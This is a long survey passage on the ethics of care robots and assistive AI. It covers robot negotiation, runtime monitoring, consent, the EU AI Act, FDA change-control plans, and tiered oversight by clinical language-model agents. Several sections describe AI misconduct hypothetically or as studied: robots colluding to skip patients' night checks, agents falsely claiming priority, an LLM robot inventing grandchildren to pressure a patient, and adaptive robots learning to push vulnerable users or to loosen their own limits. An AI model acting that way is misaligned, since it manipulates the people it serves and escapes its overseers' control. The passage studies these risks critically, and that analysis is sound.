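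*Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proves that if messages can disappear and a monitor must answer by a deadline, it will sometimes be wrong unless it can answer "unknown". Numbering the messages helps, because a monitor that receives message 7 but not message 6 can detect that one is missing. Sending regular reports even when nothing has happened also helps, because a missing report is then a warning. In experiments with a robot swarm, a simpler coordinator wrongly reported three times that all was well, while the paper's system never made this error.

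The robot still needs a rule for what to do when the answer is "unknown", such as "unless it is unknown whether she has had her dose, in which case ask the nurse".

The robot might also be able to infer actions it did not see. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) presents monitors that do this from the actions they observe. For instance, if a tablet has disappeared from a locked drawer that only the dispenser can open, the dispenser must have taken it out.

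False reports are harder to deal with than missing ones. In *On the Solvability of Sound Distributed Verification under Byzantine Faults*, Rodríguez, Bonakdarpour and colleagues (2026) calculate how many monitors must witness each fact for all the working monitors to reconstruct everything that happened. Each fact needs at least *t* + 1 witnesses if up to *t* monitors may stop working, and at least 2*t* + 1 if up to *t* may lie. With one possible liar, three witnesses are enough because at least two are honest and the liar can't produce two matching false reports alone.

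In the woman's home, only the dispenser records whether she has taken out her tablets. A camera and a sensor on her cup could provide the other two sources, but she might reasonably prefer an occasional mistake to having three devices monitor her every time she takes a pill.

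## Robots that negotiate for users with different values

Two care robots can obey every rule and still need to use the same thing at the same moment. Suppose each is pushing a wheelchair user towards an airport lift that has room for one. No safety rule settles who goes first, and the two users may disagree. One may think elderly people should go first, while the other thinks whoever is in a hurry should.

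In *RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2025), robots negotiate on their users' behalf. The paper uses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard ethics, the laws and other rules that bind everyone, and soft ethics, individual preferences about whatever those rules leave open. The robots always follow hard ethics and negotiate only about soft ethics.

### What each robot knows about its user

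Each user has an ethical profile, which is a list of dispositions such as "give precedence to elderly people". The user grades these in a phone app, and the grades can differ from one place to another. In the researchers' main example, Alice is an athlete with an injured leg, and her profile looks like this:

| Give precedence to | Airport | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Elderly people | 2 | 2 |
| Injured people | 3 | 4 |
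| People in an emergency | 5 | 5 |
| People travelling with a pet | 2 | Not applicable |
| People with serious medical conditions | Not applicable | 3 |

The robot also stores the context as name-value pairs, such as "location: airport" and "flight time: 20:30", and uses them to pick the right column. The user's status is a separate list of true-or-false conditions, such as "injured", and each true condition activates the matching disposition.

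When a robot receives an offer, it uses only its own user's grades:

utility = grades for the other user's disclosed conditions − grades for its own user's conditions.

It accepts if the result is above zero. Alice's grade for injured people therefore determines both how readily she yields to an injured stranger and how much her own injury counts when somebody else wants to go first.

### One negotiation, offer by offer

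Bob is elderly, and his flight is about to leave from a different gate. Alice has an injured leg and is anxious about flying, which together score 4 in her profile. Bob's two conditions score 7, and no single condition can score more than 5. The robots take turns, and each new offer discloses one more condition:

| Offer | Receiver's calculation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Bob is elderly | 2 − 4 = −2 | Alice's robot refuses |
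| Alice is injured | At most 5 − 7 = −2 | Bob's robot refuses |
| Bob is elderly and has an emergency | (2 + 5) − 4 = 3 | Alice's robot accepts |

Bob takes the lift and Alice waits for the next one. If his robot had mentioned the emergency first, Alice's robot would have accepted at once (5 − 4 = 1) and never learned his age. A robot is supposed to start with the conditions that its own user grades highest, but it can't tell which of them will persuade the other robot, because the robots never exchange profiles.

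A robot that has run out of conditions sends an empty offer and keeps listening. When neither robot has anything left to disclose, they stop without an agreement and fall back on a default rule, such as first come, first served.

The robots bargain only by revealing more about their users. This is unusual, because neither robot lowers its demands or offers anything in return. The profiles and conditions therefore largely determine the result, except when both users are considerate. If Alice grades old age above injury and Bob grades injury above old age, the robot that makes the first offer gets the lift.

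### Tests on two robots

Memon and colleagues tested the system on two small Turtlebot 4 robots. They invented ten users, wrote profiles for them with 17 dispositions, and worked out by hand how each of the 45 pairs should settle a dispute in an airport and in a hospital. They ran every negotiation four times.

The robots produced the expected result every time, whichever robot started. They reached an agreement in 140 of the 180 airport runs (77.8%) and 132 of the 180 hospital runs (73.3%). The 2026 journal version summarises this as agreement in more than 73% of scenarios. A negotiation took 0.67 seconds on average and never much more than a second.

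In the other runs, neither user's profile favoured giving way. The tests used fuller versions of Alice and Bob. Alice is now pregnant as well as injured, and Bob has health problems and speaks English as a second language. If each condition activates the disposition it most obviously matches, their published grades give these results:

| Calculation | Airport | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's robot: Bob's conditions minus hers | 10 − 13 = −3 | 16 − 17 = −1 |
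| Bob's robot: Alice's conditions minus his | 9 − 14 = −5 | 14 − 13 = 1 |
| Result | No agreement | Alice goes first |

These match the outcomes that Memon and colleagues report for the pair. Sixteen of the 45 pairs had different results in the two places.

Memon and colleagues describe their scoring as utilitarian, but a utilitarian would normally add up the benefits to both people. At the airport, sending Alice first scores 13 in her profile and 9 in Bob's, for a total of 22. Sending Bob first scores 10 and 14, for a total of 24. Adding the scores would therefore send Bob first, in a case that the robots leave to the default rule. One problem with adding the scores is that a 4 from Alice may not mean the same as a 4 from Bob.

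The 73% figure is weak evidence about real airports because it depends on ten invented people. Memon and colleagues also suggest that the narrow range of grades may have lowered the number of agreements. Two passengers with the same injury and identical profiles would always tie, and a tie counts as a refusal.

To test larger profiles, they generated random users. With the software running on the robots, the average times in seconds were:

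| Dispositions in profile | 10% active | 25% active | 50% active | All active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 1.35 | 2.96 |
| 50 | 0.62 | 1.38 | 2.69 | 6.27 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 2.74 | 5.27 | 11.5 |

Negotiation time depends much more on the number of active conditions than on the length of the profile. Negotiations with about 25 active conditions took between 2.7 and 3 seconds whether the profile had 25, 50 or 100 dispositions. Each extra condition can add a round of messages, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. Running the negotiation on a separate computer cut the time by about half. None of the invented users had more than eight active conditions, so speed is unlikely to be a problem.

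Privacy is a bigger concern. The robots disclose as little as they can at each step, but in a close negotiation they still end up disclosing everything. In the hospital, Alice wins by one point, so her robot has to tell Bob's that she is injured, pregnant, receiving prenatal care, emotionally distressed and uneasy in crowds. At the airport, both robots disclose every condition and still don't agree. Users may withhold a condition, but this weakens their case.

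*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, avoids some of this by using only one robot, which is guiding one person when another asks for help. The robot holds the profiles of everyone involved and takes each side of the negotiation in turn, so no user's details go to another user's robot. In the paper's example, a woman with a small child needs a bathroom and an elderly man interrupts to ask for the pharmacy. He grades small children at 5 and old age at 4, so the robot stays with the woman. In simulation, the robot decided within 1.5 seconds and could handle more than two users.

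### Robots built on different moral theories

RobEthiChor needs both robots to use the same negotiation protocol and to recognise each other's conditions. In a care home with robots from several makers, one might follow fixed duties while another compares consequences. Vivek Nallur and Rem Collier's *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems* proposes that such robots work out a shared code of conduct by dealing with one another repeatedly.

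The idea comes partly from David Hume, who thought that people learn what is right from each other's approval and disapproval, and partly from David Gauthier's argument that rational agents can agree to limit their own behaviour. Nallur and Collier would put the agents through a tournament of different games, for example 100 rounds of one game followed by 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent can simulate the consequences of its actions, recognise agents it has met before, and propose a rule that others accept or reject. Agents keep to the rules they have accepted, and selection favours codes that benefit the agents that hold them. A code that most agents still hold at the end becomes the ethics of that society.

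The proposal would suit a care home better than an airport, because a care home's robots meet every day and can remember who cooperated. But it reports no results, and evolutionary success is a doubtful test of morality. Suppose two robots agree to skip each other's night-time checks so that both can recharge. This code benefits both robots, but the patients can't punish them for it because the patients aren't players in the game.

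Nallur and Collier recognise that agents might settle on a stable code that people find unacceptable. They suggest a formal grammar that prevents agents from constructing illegal codes. The designers would then have to list in advance what no code may contain, which is some of the work that letting agents agree on a code was supposed to save them.

### When a whole care home has to decide

A care home also has to decide which people and machines may take part in a decision. In *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making*, Frasheri, Struhar and colleagues (2022) present a framework called Caesar for groups of software agents and people. They named it after Julius Caesar because his killing by a group of senators raises the questions of whether the group's decision was ethical and who should answer for it.

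Their main example is a home for elderly people where doctors, nurses, caretakers and robots send each other requests. Each has a role and a rank. Only a doctor can approve a prescription, for instance, and a nurse robot ranks above a caretaker robot. Suppose somebody asks the nurse robot to increase a patient's dose. The robot makes three checks:

| Layer | What it contains | What the robot checks |
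|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot's ethical rules, role and rank | Would the dose exceed the permitted limit and harm the patient? |
| 2 | Security, safety and privacy settings | May this person change a dose? |
| 3 | Trust | What is the sender's rank, and how did earlier requests from this sender turn out? |

The results go back to the first layer, which makes the decision and can sometimes override a setting. For example, if only an intern is available for an urgent procedure, the second layer reports a breach of the safety settings, and the first layer compares that breach with the risk of doing nothing.

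If a request fails the checks, a robot with a fixed level of autonomy stops and waits for a supervisor. A robot with adjustable autonomy may raise its own rank and try to resolve the matter. It can also refuse a person's request to change its settings if it judges the request unethical. This protects patients from a malicious visitor, but a robot with a badly written rule could also overrule a competent nurse.

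When medicine runs short, staff and robots decide together who gets it, and a patient can give up a dose for someone else. If they can't agree, nobody gets any, which is a much harsher default than waiting for the next lift. Caesar organises the discussion, but Frasheri and colleagues leave open which patients should have priority.

It mainly helps with accountability. Each layer can log its result, and senders can sign their requests digitally so that they can't deny them later. Suppose a robot lets an unauthorised visitor into a patient's room. The log might show that the robot's ethical rules worked properly but that someone had tricked it into lowering its security settings. Investigators would still have to find out how, and decide who was at fault. They might also find that something unrelated to the robot's decision, such as a faulty sensor, caused an injury.

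Keeping these records takes storage and computing time, and the people involved lose some privacy. RobEthiChor's robots instead delete the offers they exchanged when a negotiation ends, so a passenger who missed her flight could not find out why her robot had given way. A compromise might be to keep the scores and delete the medical details, although the scores alone wouldn't show whether the other robot had lied.

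### Wrong profiles and false claims

RobEthiChor can only be as accurate as the grades in its profiles, and few people could say with confidence whether they meant 1 or 2. If Bob had graded elderly people at 2 instead of 1 for the hospital, he and Alice would have tied and the robots would not have agreed.

Memon and colleagues leave building profiles to other research, such as work on questionnaires. They had no profiles from real users, and plan experiments to test whether people accept the system. Users can take back control and talk to each other directly. This seems sensible when two people are waiting at the same lift. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) accept that ethical preferences are rarely fully known or stable, and want designers to specify how a system should update them.

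A user can also misstate their profile on purpose, and nobody can prove that a preference is false. Someone who gives 5 to their own conditions and 0 to everything else will never yield, but will still benefit from other people's generosity. This works especially well for whoever arrived first, because the default rule then gives them the lift.

Lying about a condition is just as simple. In the airport test, Alice could have won by claiming that she was disabled and travelling with a dependent. Bob grades each of these conditions at 3, so the two claims would have raised her score with his robot from 9 to 15, above his own 14.

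Frasheri and colleagues simulated this kind of lie with five self-driving cars at a junction, where the traffic light turned green for any car that claimed priority. Across 800 runs of each scenario, a car that falsely claimed priority arrived sooner on average and delayed the others, including one with a real right to priority. The researchers suggest that cars could keep a record of each other's claims to identify repeat liars. They had not yet implemented Caesar's trust calculations, so the simulation didn't test this remedy.

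RobEthiChor assumes that the robots are collaborators. Reichert and colleagues make a similar assumption but add some checks. Their robot verifies a flight emergency by scanning the boarding pass, and detects some other emergencies with its sensors. This would catch a false claim about a flight, but probably not one about anxiety. Asking for a medical certificate would catch more lies, but it would also demand proof from people who are already distressed.

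### People without a robot, and rules beyond bargaining

A passenger on crutches who has no robot may also be waiting for the lift. The robots' negotiation would not account for her, even if both users would gladly let her go first. Memon and colleagues limit their method to two robots and exclude third parties, and the single robot in the follow-up serves only registered customers. Autili and colleagues argue that negotiation should also cover people who are affected by a system but don't use it, such as those whose homes a drone flies over while monitoring the environment. They present this as a challenge for future research. Someone would also have to decide who represents the neighbours in such a negotiation.

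Hard ethics is supposed to keep the most important matters out of negotiation. In RobEthiChor, an emergency or a higher-priority rule can overrule the robots at any stage. This protection works only if someone has identified the case in advance. With Alice's hospital grades, a user whose only condition is an injured leg would refuse to yield to a patient who lacks oxygen, because 3 − 4 = −1. To prevent this, the hospital would have to classify lack of oxygen as an emergency before the two robots met.

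A user can also give disabled people a grade of 0. An airport that accepted such a profile would let a stranger's opinion affect how long a disabled passenger waits. Many people would object to that, and it may be illegal in some places. A runtime enforcer like the one for the rehabilitation centre could apply a fixed rule about access first and let the robots negotiate only when that rule leaves the choice open.

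## When assistive software adapts to its user

A robot that bargains with a user's ethical profile leaves the profile as the user wrote it, but other assistive software adapts as it learns about the user, which can affect her decisions as well as her comfort. Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues (2026) studied a small case of this in *Never say never*. They had ChatGPT-3.5 play a social robot that comes to take an elderly patient to physiotherapy, and varied what the model knew.

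### Fourteen conversations about physiotherapy

Every version of the robot had the basic task of persuading the patient. The researchers then added different combinations of six pieces of information. Two described the robot's personality (expressive, assertive), two described the patient (85 years old, formerly an administrative assistant), and two described the situation (the time of day, the benefits of physiotherapy). They tested 14 versions and generated one conversation with each. The patient was fictional and always gave the same four replies, which became more serious as the conversation went on:

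| The patient's reply | How the 14 robots responded |
|---|---|
| Not in the mood | None offered an alternative |
| Still not up for it | Four strongly recommended going, four offered alternatives, and most of the others asked why |
| Pain in the knee | Most suggested an adjusted session, three of them strongly, and three offered something else instead |
| Feels like flu | All 14 stopped persuading |

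Physiotherapists and carers in the group's earlier research said that a robot should try three times before giving up, and should stop if attending the session could harm the patient. By that standard, four robots gave up too early. Others may have pushed a patient with a painful knee too hard, because nobody had told the model that adjusted sessions were available. One robot warned that missing the session might set back the patient's progress, although its instructions didn't mention progress.

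Vonschallen and colleagues suggest that knowing the patient's age made the robot more responsible. They report that only two robots asked about the patient's reasons after the first refusal, and both were among the five that knew the age. But so were two of the three robots that pushed hardest despite the knee pain. Each version had only one conversation, so either pattern could be chance. The researchers later generated five of the conversations 100 times each and found that the wording stayed fairly similar. This doesn't show that the robot gave up at the same point each time, since "you should go today" and "you shouldn't go today" share most of their words.

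In a second study, 27 people rated messages from five of the conversations. They found the robot more convincing when it was given a personality, and slightly more convincing when it was given the patient's age and former job. The raters were 36 on average, and all had been to physiotherapy. The study therefore measured how persuasive the messages seemed to observers and didn't test whether they would get a reluctant patient out of bed.

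### How the robot helps and what it steers toward

Software can adapt how it helps a patient, for example by speaking slowly or waiting until she has had breakfast. It can also adapt what it steers her toward, such as physiotherapy, exercise at home or rest. Few people would object to slower speech, but changing what the software steers her toward needs a better justification because it affects what she does with her day.

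The physiotherapy study shows how easily one kind of adaptation can lead to the other. The robots all had the same goal and differed only in personality and information, but when the patient refused a second time, some told her that staying was fine and others told her to come. One robot also talked about playing with grandchildren, although nobody had told it that the patient had any. That could count as a friendly manner of speaking, but it also puts emotional pressure on her to go.

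Some people who might use such devices make a similar distinction. For *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance* (2025), Löbe and Petersen interviewed 12 people with dementia and 15 family carers in Germany about three devices, illustrated with short comic strips. One device helps a person put clothes on in the right order, and a more advanced version also suggests what to wear. Some interviewees accepted help with the order, but many rejected instructions or choices of clothing that the wearer couldn't change. Most participants with dementia had never used these devices, so they were describing how they expected to feel about them.

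### Agreeing to software that will change

When an elderly woman agrees to a care robot, she agrees to what somebody has explained to her. A year later, the robot may have learned to estimate her mood from her voice, which nobody mentioned when she agreed. *Legal protection of personal health information in medical AI applications in China* (2026) argues that one-time consent is increasingly inadequate when medical software keeps putting health data to new uses. *Ethical issues in assistive ambient living technologies for ageing well* (Panico, Cordasco and colleagues, 2020) warns that someone may even install a device without the user's knowledge, especially if the user has dementia.

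One reply is that people often agree to relationships that will change. The woman doesn't sign a new form whenever her nurse gets to know her better. But she can usually tell what her nurse has learned about her, while she can't see what a software update has changed.

Designers could instead ask for consent again at certain points. Novitzky, Smeaton and colleagues, in *Ethics of AAL for People with Dementia*, propose "rolling informed consent" for people with dementia who take part in developing assistive technology. *Consent in flux* (2026) applies a similar idea to brain implants. It recommends asking again once a participant can control the implant reliably, when the implant has significantly affected daily life, and as the trial nears its end.

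A home robot is much less invasive, but it could ask again before it uses a new kind of data or pursues a new goal. It wouldn't need to ask before speaking more slowly. If it asked about every small change, the woman would probably start saying yes without listening.

### Monitoring as the price of personal help

A fall alarm can discard data from ordinary days, but software that adapts to a person needs those data, because it can't recognise an unusually bad night without knowing how that person normally sleeps. A rule that permits more intrusion as urgency rises, like the one in the Évry system, would therefore conflict with this kind of learning.

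Schicktanz and Schweda (2021), in *Aging 4.0?*, contrast using a monitoring system with visiting the doctor. A patient decides what to tell her doctor, but the user of a monitoring system produces data constantly. They think it is unrealistic to expect anyone to consciously control so much data.

Many of Löbe and Petersen's interviewees vehemently rejected permanent tracking by a GPS bracelet. They were also wary of a camera system that detects early signs of negative emotions and alerts a carer, even though it transmits no pictures or sound. One man with dementia said a camera following him would make him want to go somewhere else. Keeping the data inside the house would address only part of the objection, since people can also dislike being observed by a machine.

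But monitoring can protect privacy in other ways. Schicktanz and Schweda point to interviews in which people with serious physical disabilities welcomed technical help with some kinds of bodily hygiene. A machine in the bathroom may be less embarrassing than a human helper. In *eFRIEND* (2014), Jones, Hara and Augusto cite a project in which older people didn't feel watched and thought the monitoring was worth accepting to stay out of an institution.

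People who feel this way should be free to accept the trade, but they can't accept it on behalf of everyone who comes to the house. Panico and colleagues note that some devices raise privacy issues for visitors too.

### What she does and what she says she wants

Adaptive software often infers its user's preferences from their behaviour. This is practical because stated preferences go out of date and few people want to keep answering questions.

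Schicktanz and Schweda worry that users may then never get to make some decisions themselves. Their example is a home that sets the heating to a temperature it has calculated to be best. They argue that people should be able to choose which decisions to keep. The woman might happily leave the heating to the software but want to choose for herself when to get up.

Inference is also unreliable when the software has influenced the behaviour it learns from. Suppose the robot asks the woman every morning to come to physiotherapy. On each of the first three mornings she refuses twice and then gives in, and on the fourth she goes at once. She may have started to enjoy the sessions, or she may have learned that refusing is pointless. The attendance record is the same in both cases, so the robot would have to ask her.

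Jones and colleagues want users to be able to adjust and override the software, on the principle that the user is in command and the computer obeys. The principle works well for most everyday choices, and it still allows the software to learn. For example, the software could suggest a change to one of the user's stated preferences and wait for her to confirm it.

Panico and colleagues add that hidden behaviour, even when it is meant to help, can conflict with fidelity, the principle that users must be able to trust their devices. If the robot mentions her friends only because this makes her more likely to exercise, she may feel deceived when she finds out.

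### When the user has dementia

An override is less useful to someone who doesn't always understand what she is overriding. But a diagnosis of dementia doesn't by itself show that a person can't decide. *Implications of Public Disclosure of Personal Information in a Mobile Alert App* (2025) recommends assessing capacity when the person is least confused and seeking consent again as the condition progresses.

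A pilot study in Italy, the Netherlands and Taiwan gave the wishes of people with dementia precedence over their families' input. According to *A Dashboard for Managing an Ecosystem and People With Dementia* (2025), the researchers monitored consent throughout, and participants could withdraw at any time. This shows how a study can respect people's changing capacity to consent, but a study has staff to notice when someone wants to stop, and a woman at home with a robot may have no one to do this.

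Earlier instructions create a harder problem. Suppose that before she develops dementia, the woman tells the robot to keep urging her to walk however much she complains. Two years later she complains every morning. The argument for following her instruction is that she understood the consequences when she gave it. But she is now the one in distress, and she may no longer care about the reasons she had then.

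*Moral conflicts and ethical perspectives in dementia care* (2025) reports that the researchers Vulliermet and Kenis reject a sharp division between a "then self" and a "now self". They want advance directives to take account of the person's present needs and identity. In this case, the robot could respect the purpose of her instruction by still suggesting a walk each morning, but accept a clear refusal instead of using the instruction against her.

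*Artificial intelligence in dementia care* (2026) calls for safeguards that adapt as a person's capacity changes. For example, a care robot could save important questions for the hours when the person is usually most alert. The data it needs for this could also reveal when the person is most likely to give in, and a robot rewarded for persuading them might learn to ask then. A robot trained this way also shouldn't judge the person's capacity, because it could learn to treat refusals as signs of confusion.

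### Lost skills and uneven help

Panico and colleagues warn that overusing assistive devices can cause people to lose skills. Adaptation could make this worse. Suppose a robot helps the woman with her cardigan whenever she hesitates for 30 seconds. She gets less practice and hesitates more often, so the robot learns to step in after 20 seconds.

She might have lost the skill anyway, and without the robot she would have to wait for a carer. The robot could also learn to wait a little longer each week, so that she does as much as she can herself. The result depends largely on whether the designer rewards the robot for dressing her quickly or for the number of buttons she does up. Neither Panico and colleagues nor Löbe and Petersen measured skills over time, so the size of this risk is unknown.

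Assistive software may also work better for some people than for others. *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in dementia research* (Ko and Cho, 2026) covers 18 reviews, ten of which raised concerns about algorithmic bias. Several also reported that the available data were too limited or too uniform. Most of the reviews dealt with diagnosis and early prediction, so they provide only indirect evidence about robots and other devices in the home.

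Adaptation can reduce such differences as the software gradually learns about the individual, but only if it can interpret her responses. If the robot often fails to understand the woman's accent, it may miss her refusals and infer that she likes being asked. Designers therefore need to test how well the software works for different groups before it starts to learn, and again afterwards.

### When patient and family want different things

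Löbe and Petersen found that people with dementia and their carers differed most clearly about safety and privacy. Some carers were willing to restrict a relative's privacy for the sake of safety, while some people with dementia would accept more danger to keep their privacy or independence. One man predicted that someone who kept going to a lake against instructions would be reproached afterwards, because his GPS bracelet would show where he had been.

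Carers have legitimate interests too. One woman said an aggressive argument affects her long after it ends and welcomed a system that might warn her. Novitzky and colleagues still consider a device harder to justify if it benefits only carers or other third parties.

Software that learns from feedback can settle disagreements between its users without anyone noticing. If a daughter rates her mother's assistive robot in an app every evening and the mother never does, the robot will adapt to the daughter. A designer could let the daughter's ratings affect only what concerns her directly, such as when she receives alerts, and let the mother's responses determine what the robot encourages the mother to do. But if the mother can no longer give useful feedback, someone has to represent her, and that person may well be the daughter.

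### Ethical preferences as requirements that change

Autili and colleagues want software engineers to treat ethical preferences as requirements that a system revises while it runs. They argue that even a clearly stated preference may have several reasonable interpretations, so designers should leave "empty slots" for preferences and write *meta-requirements*, which specify how the system obtains, updates and enforces those preferences.

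For example, a fixed requirement for the woman's robot might be "no camera in the bedroom". Meta-requirements might instead be that only she can change where the robot uses its camera, that the robot must ask her again after a hospital stay, and that it must record the reason for every change. She could then allow the camera after a bad fall and ban it again once she has recovered.

However, a rule that adapts may stop constraining anything. If the robot can revise the limit on how often it urges her to exercise, and learns that a fourth request often works, it may raise the limit from three to four. Autili and colleagues ask how a system can update ethical requirements without enabling manipulation or violating privacy, but say they offer no concrete solution and leave the question to future research.

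They can reply that laws and safety rules stay fixed whatever the user prefers. This protects her from the worst outcomes, but hardly any laws specify how many times a robot may ask someone to exercise. The system may still revise most of the everyday choices discussed here.

Designers therefore also need to limit how far a rule can move. Suppose the woman agrees to one hour of camera use a day, and the robot may increase this by 10% a month unless she objects. After a year it could use the camera for

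1.1¹² ≈ 3.1 hours a day,

although no single increase broke the rule. A limit based on her original agreement, such as "never more than 90 minutes without asking", would prevent this drift. The robot could also be free to reduce its camera use by itself but need her permission to increase it. This would sometimes delay a helpful change, which seems a reasonable price for keeping her in control.

Autili and colleagues also want systems to record the preferences, constraints and circumstances behind each adaptation. These records could help a nurse notice that the robot has become more insistent, but only if someone reads them. They may also be harder to interpret when several language-model agents contribute to a decision.

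### Two legal limits

Assistive software can't adapt its way out of Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's AI Act, which bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Orrick's *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on the Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) and Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explain that the practice must have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so.

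The word "effect" is important for software that learns. A robot might learn by trial and error that the woman agrees to buy things in the evening, when she is confused. If it used this to sell her services she couldn't afford, the ban could apply even if no designer intended the result.

Ordinary encouragement is less likely to break the law. Inside Privacy reports that the European Commission's guidelines distinguish exploitation from "lawful persuasion". A system is likely to count as lawful persuasion if it works transparently, makes free and informed consent easier and follows the other relevant laws. A robot that openly explains why the woman should go to physiotherapy would probably qualify. Even one that invented grandchildren to persuade her might fall outside this ban, because a physiotherapy session is unlikely to cause significant harm.

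The ban also covers only certain vulnerabilities. Holla's *The AI Act Explained* says that "vulnerability" should be read broadly, to include cognitive, emotional and physical susceptibility, but only when it results from one of the three listed causes. A healthy 50-year-old grieving for her husband might be very easy to influence, but the ban wouldn't cover her on the basis of grief alone. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)*, a compliance guide, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of turnover.

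Under guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI can include a *predetermined change control plan* in its application to market the device. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that the manufacturer can then make the authorised changes without a new application for each. According to Akin Gump's *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), a plan should contain the planned modifications, a method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact.

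A plan for a fall detector might look like this, with a figure invented for illustration:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Modification | Retrain the detector on new movement data |
| Method | Release a new version only if it detects at least 95% of the falls in a fixed set of test recordings |
| Impact assessment | Estimate whether the new version will cause more false alarms |

Because every version has to pass the same test, small changes can't gradually lower the standard. Some modifications still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Turning the fall detector into a test for dementia would presumably require one.

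The FDA published a final version of the guidance in December 2024 and another in August 2025. Its recommendations are for medical devices, so they may not apply to a robot sold only for companionship. They also focus on whether a device remains safe and effective, and the plan is an arrangement between the manufacturer and the regulator. A manufacturer could follow its plan for a fall detector without the woman knowing that the device is learning how she walks. Her care provider could use the same three headings to tell her what the software may change, who will check it, and how it might affect her.

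## Teams of language-model agents in clinical work

A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and a language-model agent uses one to make its decisions. The robot that urged patients to go to physiotherapy was a single language model following short instructions. Other researchers give several models different jobs, such as nurse, pharmacist and specialist, and have them discuss a patient. An agent's rules are usually written in ordinary sentences, so a doctor can read them, but a prover can't check whether the model will follow them.

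### Four ways to give a language model a rule

Suppose a hospital's agents must not tell a patient's daughter the diagnosis unless the patient has agreed. The hospital could apply this rule in four ways, and each can fail:

| Method | How it works | How the diagnosis could still get out |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The model receives the rule along with every request | The daughter falsely claims that her mother has agreed, and the model accepts this |
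| Retrieved documents | A search program finds relevant passages in the hospital's policies and adds them to the request | The search finds a passage about helping relatives but misses the one about consent |
| Reviewing agent | A second model reads each answer before it goes out | The second model accepts the same false claim |
| Check on tool use | An ordinary program blocks messages to anyone who isn't on the patient's list | The daughter is on the list for appointment times, and the agent mentions the diagnosis in an appointment notice |

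An instruction makes a forbidden answer less likely but, unlike a social law, does not rule it out. A model may also follow an instruction for one wording of a request and break it for another, and nobody can test every wording.

A check on tool use comes closest to a formal rule because it is ordinary code, so a designer can prove that it blocks every message to an unauthorized recipient. But the proof does not cover what a permitted message reveals.

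### How Tiered Agentic Oversight handles a case

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, rely mainly on reviewing agents, which they organise like a hospital hierarchy. In one of their examples, a doctor has prescribed the wrong medicine to a 21-year-old woman who has kidney failure and a pacemaker. The doctor asks for a 50-word text message apologising to her. The system handles the request in five steps:

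1. **Recruiting.** One model decides what expertise the case needs. Here it picks a pharmacist, a specialist in internal medicine, and an expert in medical ethics or risk management.
2. **Routing.** Another model assigns each expert to a tier. Tier 1 does a quick screening, tier 2 reviews the case in depth, and tier 3 deals with the most complex or critical cases.
3. **Review.** Starting with the lowest tier, each agent rates the risk as low, medium, high or critical. It also gives its confidence from 0 to 1, its reasons, and a yes or no on whether to escalate. Agents in the same tier can discuss the case first.
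4. **Escalation.** The case may move up to the next tier, whose agents have the earlier opinions.
5. **Final decision.** One more model reads all the opinions and discussions and writes a recommendation.

The experts are general-purpose language models with different instructions, not models trained in pharmacy or ethics. There are at most three agents in tier 1, two in tier 2 and one in tier 3. A case moves up when

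(one agent or the whole tier asks for escalation) and (the next tier accepts).

Agents in the next tier can refuse a case and send it back with comments. Tier 2 accepted 85% of requests, and tier 3 accepted about 70%. If the router assigned no agents to the next tier, the case stays where it is, because the system doesn't recruit more later.

In the example, the pharmacist and the internal medicine specialist both rate the risk as high, and the tier 3 expert rates it as critical. The final recommendation is to investigate the error at once, take corrective action, report to regulators and consult a lawyer. As printed, it includes neither the apology nor an instruction to warn the patient. She may still be taking the wrong medicine, so warning her seems more urgent than consulting a lawyer.

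Ordinary code moves the case between tiers, so a designer could prove, for instance, that the next tier always considers an escalation request. Kim and colleagues suggest using formal methods on this part of the system in future. Such a proof wouldn't show that the agents request escalation when they should. They are instructed to escalate if a case is high-risk or complex, if it needs different expertise, or if they are unsure, and the model has to judge whether any of these conditions applies.

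The system can also request human review of a case. The agents tended to be more confident in the cases where it did. The system rated most cases with a confidence above 0.9 as high or critical risk, so it seems to request review because a case is dangerous rather than because confidence is low. This is sensible, but it gives little protection when the agents are confident that a dangerous case is safe.

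### Results on five benchmarks

Kim and colleagues compared their system with single models and with other ways of combining several models, such as voting and debate. These are the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Single model | Best alternative | Tiered team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSafetyBench | Requests that violate medical ethics | 4.42 | 4.81 | 4.85 |
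| Red teaming | Realistic medical prompts that tend to produce false, unsafe or privacy-breaching answers | 48.5 | 60.6 | 64.6 |
| SafetyBench | Multiple-choice questions about physical and mental health | 90.8 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Medical Triage | Choices that should follow an assigned moral principle | 53.2 | 57.1 | 62.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench | Health questions with images meant to provoke unsafe answers | 84.7 | 89.2 | 90.3 |

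(The first benchmark uses a scale from 1 to 5, and the others use percentages.)

The team came first on all five, but some leads were small. Its 0.7-point lead on SafetyBench was within the margin of error of about 2 points. Its largest lead was 8.2 points, on red teaming with the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. With OpenAI's o3, it tied with debate on SafetyBench and came second on MedSafetyBench, behind a single model that played all three tiers.

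The paper describes MedSafetyBench scores as measures of harmfulness, so lower should be safer, but its tables treat the highest score as the best. The researchers presumably reversed the scale. If they didn't, their team of agents gave the most harmful answers of all the methods in the table.

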